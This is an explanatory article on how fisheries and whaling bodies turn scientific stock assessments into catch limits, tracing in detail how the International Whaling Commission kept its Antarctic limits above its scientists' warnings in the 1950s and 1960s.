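# Fisheries and whaling bodies that overrode their own scientific advice

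## How does scientific advice become a catch limit?

Early in 1989, scientists at Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans calculated that the country's own target fishing rate allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes of northern cod that year. The limit for 1989 was 235,000 tonnes (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*).

A stock is a population of fish or whales that scientists assess and governments manage as one unit. Northern cod, for example, is the cod stock off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. A catch limit, called the total allowable catch (TAC) in fisheries documents, is the most that all boats together may take from a stock in a season. A quota is one country's, fleet's or company's share of that limit.

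The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), the treaty that set up the International Whaling Commission, capped the Antarctic season's catch at 16,000 blue whale units, counting two fin whales or six sei whales as one blue whale. Northern cod had no catch limit until the early 1970s. Until then, the international body in charge mostly regulated the mesh size of nets, in the belief that a stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. Baird and colleagues judge the first cod limits, from 1973 to 1976, ineffective because they were higher than what the fleets could catch.

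### What a stock can yield

A stock at the largest size that its surroundings can support does not grow, because births only make up for deaths. When hunting thins it out, the survivors have more food and births overtake deaths. The surplus is the sustainable yield: people can take it every year and the stock stays the same size. The simplest formula for it is the logistic one:

yield = rN(1 − N/K)

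Here N is the number of animals alive, K is the number their habitat can support, and r is the population's yearly growth rate when N is far below K.

An invented whale stock has r = 0.10, K = 200,000 and N = 60,000. Its yield is 0.10 × 60,000 × 0.70, or 4,200 whales. If whalers take 10,000 instead, 54,200 remain after one year (60,000 + 4,200 − 10,000). The smaller stock yields only about 3,950, so a second catch of 10,000 leaves about 48,150 and lowers the yield to about 3,650. After eight such seasons, about 3,400 whales remain, too few for a ninth catch of 10,000.

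In this example, the formula gives its highest yield, 5,000 whales a year, when the stock is at half of K, or 100,000 whales. A yearly catch of 10,000 would therefore have been unsustainable at any stock size. Van Santen (2024), in *Fisheries Governance*, gives the same rule of thumb for fish: the sustainable catch is largest when the stock weighs about half of what it would weigh without fishing.

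A catch of 4,200 would keep the hypothetical stock at 60,000, without rebuilding it. Even with no whaling, the stock would need nine years to pass 100,000. So scientists who agree on every number in the formula can still recommend 4,200, 2,000 or zero, depending on whether their governments want to hold the stock steady or rebuild it, and how fast. Someone has to choose that goal before scientists can calculate a limit, and much of the later dispute is over who chose it.

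Fisheries scientists usually express the goal as fishing mortality, written F, which is the rate at which fishing removes fish from a stock. Because the rate is continuous, an F of 0.20 removes less than 20% of the stock in a year. If natural causes also kill cod at a rate of 0.20, as scientists usually assume, the share caught in a year is (0.20/0.40) × (1 − e^−0.40), or about 16%.

For northern cod, a target called F0.1 equalled an F of 0.20. To find F0.1, scientists plot how the average catch weight from each young fish entering the fishery changes with F. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. F0.1 is the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, and beyond it, much more fishing adds very little to the catch. If the curve has a peak, the F at that peak is called Fmax. The first northern cod limits aimed at Fmax. In 1975 the international commission's scientific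 committee advised F0.1 as the safer target, and the commission accepted. From 1977 to 1983 the advice aimed at four-fifths of F0.1, so that the stock could rebuild to a spawning biomass (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. Each change of target changed the tonnage advised for the same number of cod.

In real stocks, r and K change with water temperature, prey and predators, so the formulas fit imperfectly. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the intergovernmental science body that advises on fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic, therefore treats its targets as valid only for the medium term. This caution appears in the European Commission's *Specific Grant Agreement 4500181777 under Framework Partnership Agreement MARE/2023/ICES*, the contract under which the European Union buys advice from ICES for 2026.

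### From the survey to the quota

The yearly cycle starts with two sets of data. One comes from the fishery and records the tonnes landed, the ages of sampled fish and the catch per hour of fishing. The other comes from research vessels, which repeat the same survey every year. For northern cod, the vessels work from north to south in the autumn, a fishing company executive told Sustainable Fisheries UW (2025), a University of Washington website. Governments run and pay for most of this work, and an international body must rely on the data they send. ICES has "very limited influence" on how its member countries collect data, according to its contract, and it lacks complete data for the Barents Sea stocks. Under the whaling convention, governments reported their fleets' Antarctic catches every week, in blue whale units.

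The next step is the stock assessment, which calculates a stock's size and death rate. A common method works backwards from catches. For all the cod born in 1980, say, the assessors add up how many the boats caught in each later year, then add an allowance for natural deaths to get the number originally alive. This works well for old age groups, whose members are nearly all dead, but badly for the young ones, on which next year's limit depends. To estimate the young groups, the assessors use trends in the surveys and in the fleet's catch rates, which do not always agree. They then project the stock forward under several possible catches.

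Different bodies rely on different people to do the calculations. In Canada, the lead scientists on northern cod work for the department whose minister sets the limit, and outsiders, including the industry, join a review over the winter. At the Whaling Commission, the Scientific Committee gave the advice. Member governments named most of its scientists, and each government paid the expenses of its own commissioner and experts.

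ICES spreads the work more widely, among about 5,000 experts from 800 institutes in some 150 expert groups (ICES 2025). An expert group assesses the stock and drafts an answer, reviewers check the methods, a second group writes the advice, and an advisory committee approves it. According to ICES's *How we work*, the reviewers have no direct stake in the matter, while the advisory committee includes scientists appointed by each member government. ICES also asks all its experts to declare conflicts of interest.

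The bodies that ask ICES for advice pay its full cost, and member countries also pay a yearly contribution for science and data. ICES covers travel for the groups that draft the advice, and sometimes pays an institute to release a scientist who would otherwise have no time. The European Commission, one of the paying clients, has considerable influence over the form of the advice. Its contract lists the catch scenarios that each advice sheet must contain, starting with no fishing. Where possible, the sheet must also give the risk that an already weak stock will fall below its limit reference point, the size under which serious harm is likely. If ICES wants to revise its approach and the Commission replies that the advice might become less useful, the two must agree on how to deal with the concern before ICES decides. The client therefore helps to shape the question that ICES answers, although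 this does not show that anyone has altered the figures. ClientEarth's *Letter to European Commissioner Kadis* (2025), which 17 organisations signed before a renewal of the contract, complains that the resulting catch advice does not fully reflect the law.

Scientists usually take no part in setting the limit once they have given their advice. For northern cod, a committee of fishing interests and other stakeholders sees the results in April and makes its own recommendation. The minister decides in June, weighing the science alongside social and economic factors. In 2025 the minister set the limit at 38,000 tonnes, up from 18,000 the year before. In the European Union, the Commission uses the ICES advice to draft proposals, and the member states' fisheries ministers then negotiate the final figures. Managers sometimes agree in advance on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns the assessment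 into a limit, which leaves less to negotiate.

At the Whaling Commission each government had one vote, and changing a limit needed three-quarters of the votes cast. Just over a quarter of the voters could therefore keep an old limit in place, even against newer scientific findings. The treaty required limits to be "based on scientific findings" but also to take into account the interests of the whaling industry and its customers, so a commissioner could argue for his country's fleet within the rules. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing beyond the 200-mile zones off eastern Canada and its neighbours. Its present treaty, the *Convention on Cooperation in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries* (2017), is stricter on paper and requires members to adopt measures based on the best scientific advice available.

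Some fisheries then divide the limit into quotas. Each company or boat owner holds a sellable quota that is a fixed percentage of the limit, so the tonnage it may catch rises and falls with the limit. The whaling convention ruled out quotas for individual factory ships or groups of them, so all the Antarctic fleets shared a single limit. The season closed when weekly reports showed that the limit was nearly used up.

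Governments are mostly responsible for enforcing the rules on their own vessels. Every whaling factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them, and only that government could prosecute an offence. NAFO members may board and inspect one another's vessels on the high seas, but the state whose flag the vessel flies still decides whether to prosecute.

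Many treaties let a government legally exempt itself from a catch limit through an objection procedure, which frees a member from a decision if it objects in time. Under the whaling convention, a government had ninety days to object. If one did, the others got at least ninety days more, so that nobody had to accept a restriction that a rival had just escaped. The decision then bound only the governments that had not objected. A certificate in the University of Oregon's treaty collection records that in 1949 France alone objected to an amendment on whaling areas off Madagascar, French Africa and Australia. Under the rule, the amendment then applied to every member except France.

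NAFO began with a similar clause. The original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1980), allowed sixty days for an objection. By 1997 some delegates in a NAFO working group were blaming the procedure for the organisation's major recent conflicts. The amendments that took effect in 2017 kept the right to object but imposed "greater discipline" on its use, in the words of a U.S. Congress document. A member that objects must now explain why and may have to defend its reasons before a panel. In the meantime it must protect the stock by other means, according to committee testimony on openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliamentary debates.

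### Four things people call "ignoring the science"

An override can happen at several points in this cycle, and the evidence for it differs from one point to the next. The later sections sort each case by these four kinds:

- A limit above a stated number. The scientists give a figure and the decision makers set a higher one. Two documents are enough to prove it, and the gap is easy to measure. The cod limit for 1989 is an example, at 88% above the F0.1 catch, although on the same assessment a catch of 235,000 tonnes would have left the stock's total weight about where it was.
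- A warning without a number. The scientists report that a stock is shrinking or that catches are too high, and the limit stays put. Blame is harder to assign here. Nobody can exceed a figure that nobody gave, and a government that made a token cut can claim to have listened.
- Advice softened in advance. The scientists, or the officials above them, put forward a figure that they expect the decision makers to accept. Any study that compares published advice with the final limit will count this as obedience. To show otherwise takes drafts, minutes or the later testimony of people who were in the room.
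- A member's exit from an agreed limit. The body adopts what its scientists advised, and then one government objects and its fleet carries on. The limit looks sound in the records, so the figure to check against the advice is the total catch.

More than one of these can happen in the same season. For example, a body may set its limit above the advice and still lose a member who thinks the limit is too low. None of the four covers a limit that follows bad advice. If the assessors have overestimated a stock, the fleet will take too many fish even if the decision makers do exactly as the scientists recommend.

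## Why did the Whaling Commission keep its Antarctic limit so high in the 1950s?

The Whaling Commission inherited its way of counting whales from companies that wanted to keep up the price of whale oil, which went into soap and margarine. In the 1930/31 Antarctic season, 200 catcher boats killed more than 40,000 whales, and the 41 factory ships that processed them at sea produced 3.6 million barrels of oil. The price fell by about half within a year, and the Norwegian fleets stayed home the next season. The fullest account of what followed is *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* by Sidney Holt, a British fisheries scientist who took part in the Commission's work from 1960.

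In June 1932 the companies, most of them Norwegian or British, agreed on a joint limit and divided it among their ships. They could trade the shares, so the owner of an old ship could sell its share. The British companies insisted on counting whales rather than barrels of oil, because a company with a fixed number of whales would gain by extracting all the oil from each one. To count different species together, the companies created the blue whale unit, which assumed that a blue whale yielded 110 barrels and set equivalents for the other species. Besides the rates for fin and sei whales given earlier, it came to count two and a half humpbacks as one blue whale. The first limit was 18,584 units, converted from about two million barrels of oil.

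Some people at the time believed that the stocks could sustain such a catch. ICES had already warned governments in 1929 that the growth of whaling was "a real menace" to the stocks, and had asked for temporary measures before the research was complete, but no treaty gave anyone the power to impose a catch limit. The company agreements soon broke down. Unilever, which bought oil and owned whaling ships, left the second agreement, and then Germany and Japan sent their own fleets. Whalers killed 46,000 whales in the Antarctic in 1937/38.

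### Where 16,000 came from

Early in 1944, seven governments met in London to plan for whaling after the war. Norway proposed a limit of 16,000 units, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000. The conference adopted 16,000, which the senior scientists of these three delegations supported. Holt reports that they argued this limit would halve the 1937/38 catch, that the stocks had probably grown a little during the war, and that a short season would keep the catch sustainable. They also wanted to spare the blue whale. None of them knew how many whales there were, and later research did not confirm the wartime recovery.

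Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, calls the limit of 16,000 little more than a "guesstimate". He quotes one of the three scientists involved, who recalled that the other two were pleased when he suggested 16,000 instead of 15,000 or 20,000 because "it looked more reliable", presumably because it was a less round number.

The delegates cared more about having a limit at all than about its size. They expected the fleets to fall short of 16,000 units in the first season after the war because so few factory ships were left. They also hoped that a fixed total would discourage other countries, especially Sweden, from building new ones. The Norwegian scientist admitted that if the guess was too high, whaling would "soon be a thing of the past". Everyone assumed that a later meeting could correct the figure.

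### Why the figure was hard to correct

The 1946 convention kept the existing Antarctic limit of 16,000 units, and its rules made the number hard to lower. Under the convention, the Commission was to conserve whale stocks and so make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry. Andresen reads the first aim mainly as a means to the second. The Commission did not formally decide until 1960 that its limits should be sustainable.

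Under the three-quarters rule, four of the fifteen governments that signed the convention could block a cut. If a cut passed anyway, any government could exempt itself by objecting, and its rivals could then do the same. Holdgate (2007), in a review of Michael Heazle's book *Scientific Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling*, writes that any one of the major whaling nations could therefore obstruct a measure it disliked.

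The American delegation had insisted on the ban on national quotas, which Britain and Norway had wanted. The ban also kept the Commission from restricting the number of factory ships. Lifting it would have required a separate protocol ratified by every member.

### One limit for four species

Under a limit of 15,000 units, the fleets could kill 15,000 blue whales, 30,000 fin whales or any mixture of the two. The limit did nothing to protect blue whales, the species in most trouble. A blue whale gave nearly twice as much oil as a fin whale for a single chase, and the gunners' bonuses rose with the oil, so they went for the largest animals, which were often pregnant blue whales.

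If whalers had hunted only blue whales, scarcity would probably have ended the hunt, because the search would have cost more than the oil was worth. But income from fin whales now covered the cost of the voyage, so the catchers could keep shooting the remaining blue whales whenever they met them. Just after the war, blue and fin whales each made up roughly half of the units caught. From 1955/56, blue whales made up only 8 to 11%, but that was still about 1,200 to 1,700 animals a season.

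The change from blue to fin whales also made the industry's results look better than they were. A fin whale usually gave more than half as much oil as a blue whale, so the oil yield per unit rose as fin whales replaced blue ones. The usual explanation was better processing, but that accounted for only part of the rise.

Scientists asked several times for separate limits for each species. The Commission replied that these were impractical, and its experience with humpbacks gave that claim some support. For 1949/50 it allowed the factory ships 1,250 humpbacks, but the fleets reported their catches only once a week and had killed 2,117 by the time the hunt closed. For blue whales, the Commission preferred to delay the start of the season. In 1954 it set the opening date at 21 January, two weeks after the fin whale season opened, and in 1955 it moved the date to 1 February. It rejected a proposal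 to close a large sector of the Southern Ocean to blue whaling.

The shared limit also set off a race, later called the "whaling Olympics", because any whale that one company left alive was likely to go to another. Companies bought faster catcher boats and increased their number from 216 in 1949/50 to 270 two years later, while the limit stayed the same. In 1955/56 the season lasted only eight weeks. The non-Soviet companies then agreed to restrict the number of catchers per factory ship, but they had already paid for a large fleet and needed a high limit to earn the money back.

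### The limits season by season

The first reduction came in 1953. Holt gives the following limits and reported catches, all in blue whale units:

| Season | Limit | Reported catch | Latest advice from most of the scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949/50 | 16,000 | 16,059 | none |
| 1950/51 | 16,000 | 16,413 | none |
| 1951/52 | 16,000 | 16,006 | none on the limit |
| 1952/53 | 16,000 | 14,855 | none on the limit |
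| 1953/54 | 15,500 | 15,439 | none on the limit |
| 1954/55 | 15,500 | 15,300 | reduce in stages |
| 1955/56 | 15,000 | 14,874 | 14,500 |
| 1956/57 | 14,500 | 14,745 | a substantial cut in fin whales, total not stated |
| 1957/58 | 14,500 | 14,850 | a lower limit, no figure |
| 1958/59 | 15,000 | 15,301 | a lower limit, no figure |
| 1959/60 | 15,000 | 15,512 | a lower limit, no figure |

The true catches were higher than those reported. Russian scientists revealed in 1993 that the Soviet Union had falsified its returns for decades. Its one factory ship, the *Slava*, reported about 10% of the total catch in 1957/58 and 1958/59, but it took 13% of the true total in the first season and 15% in the second.

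The 1953 cut passed without dissent and did not require the fleets to catch less, since the new limit was 645 units above their most recent catch. In 1955 the Commission voted eleven to three for two further cuts. Its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists the new limits as 15,000 units for 1955/56 and 14,500 thereafter. The Netherlands then objected to the 14,500 limit, followed by seven other governments, including Britain, Norway, Japan and the United States.

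In 1956 the Commission tried again to lower the limit. It set 14,500 for the coming season but added a standing rule that the limit would never exceed 15,000. In 1958 it voted to keep 14,500 for another season, but all five countries with Antarctic factory ships objected, so the standing maximum of 15,000 applied to them by default. The limit therefore rose while the scientists' warnings were getting stronger.

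### The fin whale dispute

By the 1950s so few blue whales were left that a limit in blue whale units was in practice a limit on fin whales, as the historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey points out. The Scientific Committee, which the Commission set up in 1951, argued for most of the decade about whether fin whales were declining. The scientists who did most of this work came from the five countries with factory ships (Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union) and from Australia and France.

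Nobody could count the whales, so the scientists estimated the ages of dead ones. Norwegians counted ridges on the baleen plates, the horny sheets through which a whale filters its food. British scientists examined ovaries for traces of earlier pregnancies. Later the committee added a third method, using the rings in the waxy plugs that form in a whale's ears. If a catch contains few old animals, the death rate is probably high. The ovaries also indicate how often the females breed. If deaths outnumber births, the stock must be shrinking, however large it is.

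In 1954, most of the committee concluded that the fin whale was declining as well as the blue whale. They thought a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but they expected the Commission to refuse such a large cut, so they recommended lowering the limit in stages, with 14,500 units for 1955/56. Holt says the committee was "playing politics rather than offering objective technical advice". Holdgate makes the same point about the early years, when the scientists did not bother to propose limits they knew the members would reject.

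The published recommendation had already been softened, which makes the Commission look more obedient than it was. The limit for 1955/56 was only 500 units above that recommendation, and the Commission lowered it to the recommended figure a year later. But the 1955/56 limit was 3,000 to 4,000 units above the catch the scientists thought the stocks might bear.

The scientists softened their advice on more than the catch limit. They also suggested opening a closed sector of the Pacific to whaling for three years, to relieve the other sectors. They wanted to close another sector in exchange, but did not formally propose it because they expected the Commission to refuse. (Elsewhere in his history, Holt describes the opening as a decision against scientific advice.) The Commission opened the sector, which supplied 40% of the total catch in 1956/57. The fleets could therefore still fill the limit,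 but this was little evidence of how many whales remained in the waters where they had hunted before.

In March 1956 the Norwegian scientist Per Ottestad presented the first serious calculation of how the fin whale stock was changing. He had to assume the stock's size before whaling began, which was guessed at 300,000 to 350,000. The calculation persuaded the other scientists present that the catches were unsustainable and that the stock was "declining rather sharply". No Dutch scientist attended. The committee also worked out separate limits for each species, in case the Commission ever wanted them: 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales, with any sei whales counted against the fin whale figure. These added up to 15,000 units, the limit already in force that season, so the committee offered no figure for a smaller total. That July, everyone on the committee except the Dutch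 member agreed that the fin whale catch urgently needed a substantial reduction.

The following year, the French, Japanese, Norwegian and British scientists wrote that they had "no conclusive proof of a heavy decline", but that the balance of evidence justified a warning that the yearly catch was "dangerously high". They asked for a limit below 15,000 without saying how far below. In 1958, after British scientists had compared the ages of fin whales from the newly opened sector with those from elsewhere, the majority repeated the warning, again without proposing a specific limit. They repeated the warning in 1959.

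Andresen says that the majority found it difficult to put a figure on the cut. Ages and pregnancies give some idea of the rates at which whales die and breed, which may be enough to show that a stock is shrinking. But a catch limit is a number of whales, and to calculate one the scientists also needed to know how many whales were alive and how many there had once been. In the logistic formula from the previous section, a guess of 350,000 for the original stock instead of 300,000 raises the highest sustainable catch by a sixth. Most of the other inputs were no better known. In 1958 the scientists also asked for each factory ship's catches, to find out why the fleets were taking so many more sei whales, but did not get them because the figures were commercially sensitive. Holt, who is otherwise critical of the committee, thinks that its task was essentially impossible with the methods of the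 day.

Until the 1960s, the Commission overrode a warning from most of its scientific advisers rather than a recommended figure, except for the 500 units in 1955/56. It received figures for a much deeper cut only after it brought in outside experts on population dynamics.

The lack of a recommended limit mattered in the meetings. In 1954 the Commission had recorded its belief that if there were "clear signs of depletion" among fin whales, it should make a very substantial reduction at once. The committee reported a probable decline but no conclusive proof, so every government was free to decide whether the signs were clear. When the commissioners argued over the limit in 1958, they had no recommended figure, and the Netherlands proposed raising it back to 16,000 units, with humpbacks not counted.

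### Slijper and the whaling company

Dutch scientists had argued since 1953 that there was "no sufficient scientific evidence" for restricting the catch, according to Dorsey. Their leading figure was E. J. Slijper, a zoologist at the University of Amsterdam. In 1954 he told the committee that he would not reject the figure of 14,500 outright, but could not fully endorse it until he had studied it further. By 1957 he held that the evidence was too weak to support any recommendation.

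Slijper's main objection, in *Ten Years of Whale Research* (1959), was that nobody had yet checked a single age determination against a whale of known age. The estimated death rates depended on those ages, so an error in counting rings or ridges would carry through to the conclusion about the stock. He proposed marking large numbers of young whales, whose age scientists could tell from their length. When whalers killed a marked whale years later, scientists could compare its real age with the estimate.

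Slijper was right that the methods were unreliable. By the mid-1960s scientists had stopped using baleen ridges and ovary counts, and had found that their readings of the ear plugs had put fin and blue whales at half their true age. But according to Holt, the correct ages would have greatly strengthened the case that fin whales were declining fast. Slijper treated doubt about the methods as a reason to leave the catch unchanged, although an unreliable method can hide a decline as easily as it can falsely suggest one.

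Slijper's research group had close ties to the industry. The Netherlands began Antarctic whaling in 1946 with one factory ship, the *Willem Barendsz*, and a year later TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, founded the Whale Research Group. Slijper, its chairman, described these ties openly. The whaling company made a "considerable financial contribution" to the group's budget. The company's vice-president sat on the group's board, where he requested research projects and suggested how to carry them out, and its president had a standing invitation to the discussions. Two government inspectors on the *Willem Barendsz* collected nearly all of the group's material. Slijper wrote that the group had shown it could fulfil its task "of serving the economic interests of our country", and that its reports increasingly determined Dutch policy at the Commission.

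Tore Schweder, a Norwegian statistician and member of the Scientific Committee, later accused the Dutch scientists of deliberately inflating the uncertainty. In *Protecting whales by distorting uncertainty* (2001), he says that in the 1950s the uncertainty about fin whales was "consistently distorted from one quarter", and that this helped prolong the intense whaling. He had made an earlier version of this accusation to the Scientific Committee in 1992. He considers it scientific misconduct for a scientist to stir up controversy for non-scientific reasons when others have to make decisions.

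Holt wrote a rebuttal to the 1992 paper and another reply in 2001. He also briefly defends Slijper in his history of the catch negotiations. He concedes that Slijper's views fitted the position of the Dutch delegation and industry, but finds "no more than slight circumstantial evidence" of dishonesty. Holt says Slijper brought more scientific material to the 1954 meeting than any other member. Slijper also pressed hard for stricter minimum lengths, so that whalers would take older animals and leave the young ones to breed. That was at least a conservation measure, though it would not have required a lower catch limit.

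The company's money and its seat on the board are good reasons to distrust the group's advice, and nobody today would call the group independent. But a charge of deliberate distortion requires evidence that Slijper believed the fin whales were declining while he argued that nobody could know. The timing is suggestive. Dorsey quotes a New Zealand diplomat who predicted that the Dutch position would stay firm "until their whaling expedition has been sold", and he calls the forecast remarkably accurate. Yet a government can keep a scientist whose views suit it without the scientist lying. Most of the scientists who issued the warnings also came from whaling countries, so a national interest in whaling did not by itself determine a scientist's advice.

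Dorsey thinks that the Dutch dissent was enough to defeat the scientific majority, because the Commission effectively needed unanimity. The votes suggest that other governments also resisted a lower limit. In 1955 Britain opposed the limit of 15,000 and Japan the limit of 14,500, although their own scientists sat on the committee that had advised a cut. In 1958 all five countries with factory ships objected. Slijper's doubts gave these governments a respectable argument for the higher limit that their fleets already wanted.

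### The withdrawals of 1959

At the 1958 meeting, the British commissioner pointed out that the number of factory ships was growing while most scientists believed fin whales were declining. He suggested that the whaling countries hold talks outside the Commission to divide the catch among themselves.

A lower limit would hurt some of the five Antarctic whaling countries more than others. Norway had several factory ships and could take some out of service. The Netherlands had only one, which a small share could make unprofitable, so the Dutch wanted to know their share before they agreed to any total. The Soviet Union was building new ships and wanted room for them. In November 1958 the five countries met in London and provisionally gave the Soviet Union 20% of the limit for seven years from 1959/60. In return it would add no more than three factory ships to its fleet. The other four had until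 1 June 1959 to divide the remaining 80%.

Norway gave notice at the end of December that it would leave the convention unless the five reached an agreement in time. The Netherlands did the same two days later, and Japan followed in February. The four countries met in Tokyo in May and again in London in June, without success. *International Whaling Commission*, an unsigned summary of these events, records that Norway resigned at the end of the London talks and the Netherlands soon afterwards. Japan withdrew its notice and stayed.

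Nobody at the Commission's 1959 meeting proposed a new limit, so the limit of 15,000 units remained in force. Of the countries with Antarctic factory ships, it now bound only Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union. Norway and the Netherlands promised to keep most of the other rules and to set limits for their own fleets. Holt lists national limits for 1959/60 of 5,800 units for Norway, 5,100 for Japan, 3,000 for the Soviet Union, 2,500 for Britain and 1,200 for the Netherlands, a total of 17,600. The fleets reported a catch of 15,512 units. The Dutch ship went on whaling until 15 April, eight days after the season was due to end.

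## What changed when outside scientists calculated the whale catch?

In June 1960, a year after Norway and the Netherlands had left, Britain made two proposals to the Commission. One was to suspend the catch limit for at least two seasons so that the five Antarctic whaling countries could agree on their shares and Norway and the Netherlands could rejoin. The Commission accepted it, and in 1960/61 the fleets reported catching 16,434 units, more than in any other season since the war.

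Britain also proposed that three scientists calculate how large a catch the Antarctic whales could sustain. They would be experts in population dynamics, the mathematics of how births, deaths and hunting change the size of a stock. They would come from countries without Antarctic factory ships and report within a year. The Commission passed the resolution without dissent, declaring that it would bring its catch limit into line with their findings by 31 July 1964. Holt, who became one of the three, writes that Japan supported the plan only in principle, because the report would not have to go through the Scientific Committee. The planners had left that step out on purpose. The United States lobbied privately for the plan. It had promoted similar commissions for fisheries around the world and feared that they would suffer if the whaling commission collapsed.

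### The Committee of Three

By March 1961 the members were Douglas Chapman from the United States, Kenneth Radway Allen from New Zealand, and Holt. John Gulland joined them later, and the group became the Committee of Four.

The outside scientists had closer ties to whaling than the plan suggested. Holt and Gulland were British, and Britain still had factory ships, but both worked for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). New Zealand had no Antarctic factory ships, but its Minister of Marine said it had a "substantial interest in the whaling industry", according to a newspaper report, *To Attend Meeting on Whale Stocks*. The main difference between the outside scientists and the Scientific Committee was that the Commission's chairman, not the member governments, had chosen the outside scientists.

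The Commission was not used to paying for science. The whaling countries released the £8,000 for a second working meeting too late, so the scientists did not meet in Seattle until December 1962, which delayed the study by at least a year. Meanwhile, more than a million items from the existing records were put onto punch cards for a computer.

### From dead whales to living ones

In the 1950s, the Scientific Committee could report only that whale numbers were probably declining. To estimate how many whales are alive, population scientists combine three kinds of evidence.

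The outside scientists begin with catch per unit of effort. A convenient unit for whaling is the catcher-day, one catcher boat at work for one day. If the boats always search in the same way, the number of whales they catch per day rises and falls with the number in the sea. *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965), by the Committee for Whaling Statistics, a Norwegian body that published the returns of all the fleets, reports a catch of 25,289 fin whales in 1955/56 and 26,438 in 1961/62. The fleets worked 14,893 catcher-days in the first season and 29,952 in the second. The catch per catcher-day therefore fell by 48%, from 1.70 fin whales to 0.88, although the total catch alone made the stock look healthy.

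The boats' average engine power also rose by 40% between those two seasons. If a boat's catching power grows in step with its engine power, the real fall was about 63%. This correction is crude, and other things had changed too. The season was twice as long, and the crews were spending more of their time on sei whales.

The scientists can estimate the size of a stock by comparing the fall in its catch rate with the number of whales removed. Suppose the rate falls by 20% while the fleets reduce a stock by 30,000 whales, after allowing for births and natural deaths. Those 30,000 must have been about 20% of the stock, so it fell from about 150,000 to 120,000.

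The ages of the dead whales provide a second estimate of the stock's size. In a hypothetical catch of 1,000 ten-year-olds, 850 eleven-year-olds and about 720 twelve-year-olds, each age group is 15% smaller than the one before. If roughly equal numbers were born each year, about 15% of the whales die annually. If 4% die of natural causes, hunting kills the other 11%. An annual catch of 11,000 would then imply a stock of around 100,000.

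The last step is to calculate the yield, which is the number of whales that whalers can take without shrinking the stock. If young whales joining that stock of 100,000 add 8% a year and natural causes remove 4%, the yield is the remaining 4%, or 4,000 whales. A catch of 11,000 would shrink the stock by 7,000. The scientists have to repeat the calculation for each species, because each has its own stock size and breeding rate.

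### The findings of 1963

The Commission had the results at its July 1963 meeting. The scientists concluded that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. Fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units, but the catch would have to be substantially lower for the stock to grow. The fleets had killed 18,668 fin whales in the season just ended. If they kept taking more than 5,000 a year, the stock would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years. The scientists had too little evidence to give a figure for sei and sperm whales.

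They also calculated how many more whales the companies could catch by waiting. If whaling for fin whales stopped after one more season, the stock would take about eleven years to reach the size at which it could yield 20,000 whales a year. If the companies then caught 20,000 a year, their total catch would pass that of a steady 5,000 a year less than fifteen years after the halt began. But this comparison was in whales, not money, and the companies had ships to pay for during the halt. By 1975 the mathematician Colin Clark had shown that when animals multiply slowly compared with the return on other investments, an owner earns more by using them up and investing the profits elsewhere. Holt came to see the whole negotiation in that light, as an attempt to run down the industry in an orderly way.

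The commissioners considered limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units for 1963/64 and adopted 10,000, which Japan and the Soviet Union had proposed. According to Holt, many who wanted 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected at least three whaling countries to object to a deeper cut, and those objections would have restored the old limit of 15,000.

The Commission protected humpbacks throughout the southern hemisphere. It also protected blue whales in most of the Antarctic, but left open to whaling an area south of the Indian Ocean where a smaller race, the pygmy blue whale, lived. It kept the blue whale unit, arguing that no other method was practical to administer.

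The next season tested the warning. The fleets were allowed 10,000 units and reported 8,429, although some hunted until the last legal day. They caught 13,870 fin whales, a quarter fewer than the year before, and the catch per catcher-day fell from 0.83 to about 0.70.

In June 1964 Japanese scientists still estimated a much higher sustainable yield of fin whales than the Committee of Four did. The Committee rejected their estimate, but pointed out that even the Japanese figure was below the limit in force. In the 1950s the dispute with Slijper had given governments a reason to leave the limit alone, but now both sides' estimates supported lowering it.

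### No limit in 1964, and the protests

The Commission had set July 1964 as its deadline for following the science. At its meeting that June, the United States and Australia proposed a limit of 4,000 blue whale units for the coming season, then 3,000 and 2,000. Norway and Iceland proposed 6,000, and Japan and the Soviet Union 8,500. Delegates asked two members of the Committee of Four how each proposal would affect the stocks. The two replied that they could not say, partly because a limit in blue whale units did not specify which species the fleets would kill.

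No proposal passed because the whaling countries would not accept a cut as deep as the evidence required, and the others would not vote for a limit much above what the evidence supported. This time there was no old limit to fall back on, and the four countries still whaling announced a voluntary limit of 8,000 units. *International Whaling Statistics LVI* (1965), the official record of that season, presents the voluntary limit as settled, but Holt says that the Soviet Union withheld its acceptance after the Netherlands sold its ship and quota to Japan.

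FAO had already publicly expressed concern, as the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Whale Stocks Show Decline* (1964). The Commission wanted FAO to take over the stock assessments, but FAO's director-general said at the 1964 meeting that FAO would not cooperate if the results served "merely for the organization of the more efficient destruction of the resource". In 1965 Johan Ruud, the Norwegian chairman of the Scientific Committee, resigned, saying he would not preside over a committee whose advice the Commission continually ignored. Nobody else on the committee would take the chair, so Chapman, one of the outsiders, reported its views to the Commission and later became the committee's chairman.

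A special meeting in May 1965 then set a limit of 4,500 units. Oryx, a conservation journal whose parent society had observers at the meeting, reported in *The New Whaling Agreements* that the scientists had recommended no more than 2,500. In Holt's slightly different account, the Scientific Committee met after the special meeting and asked for about 2,500 if the Commission would not make further cuts binding. The Commission then promised that by 1967/68 the catch would be below what fin and sei whales together could sustain.

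FAO's warning came a year before this cut and may have contributed to it. Ruud's resignation had no visible effect on the limit, which the next regular meeting kept at 4,500. FAO continued the assessments until it withdrew in 1969.

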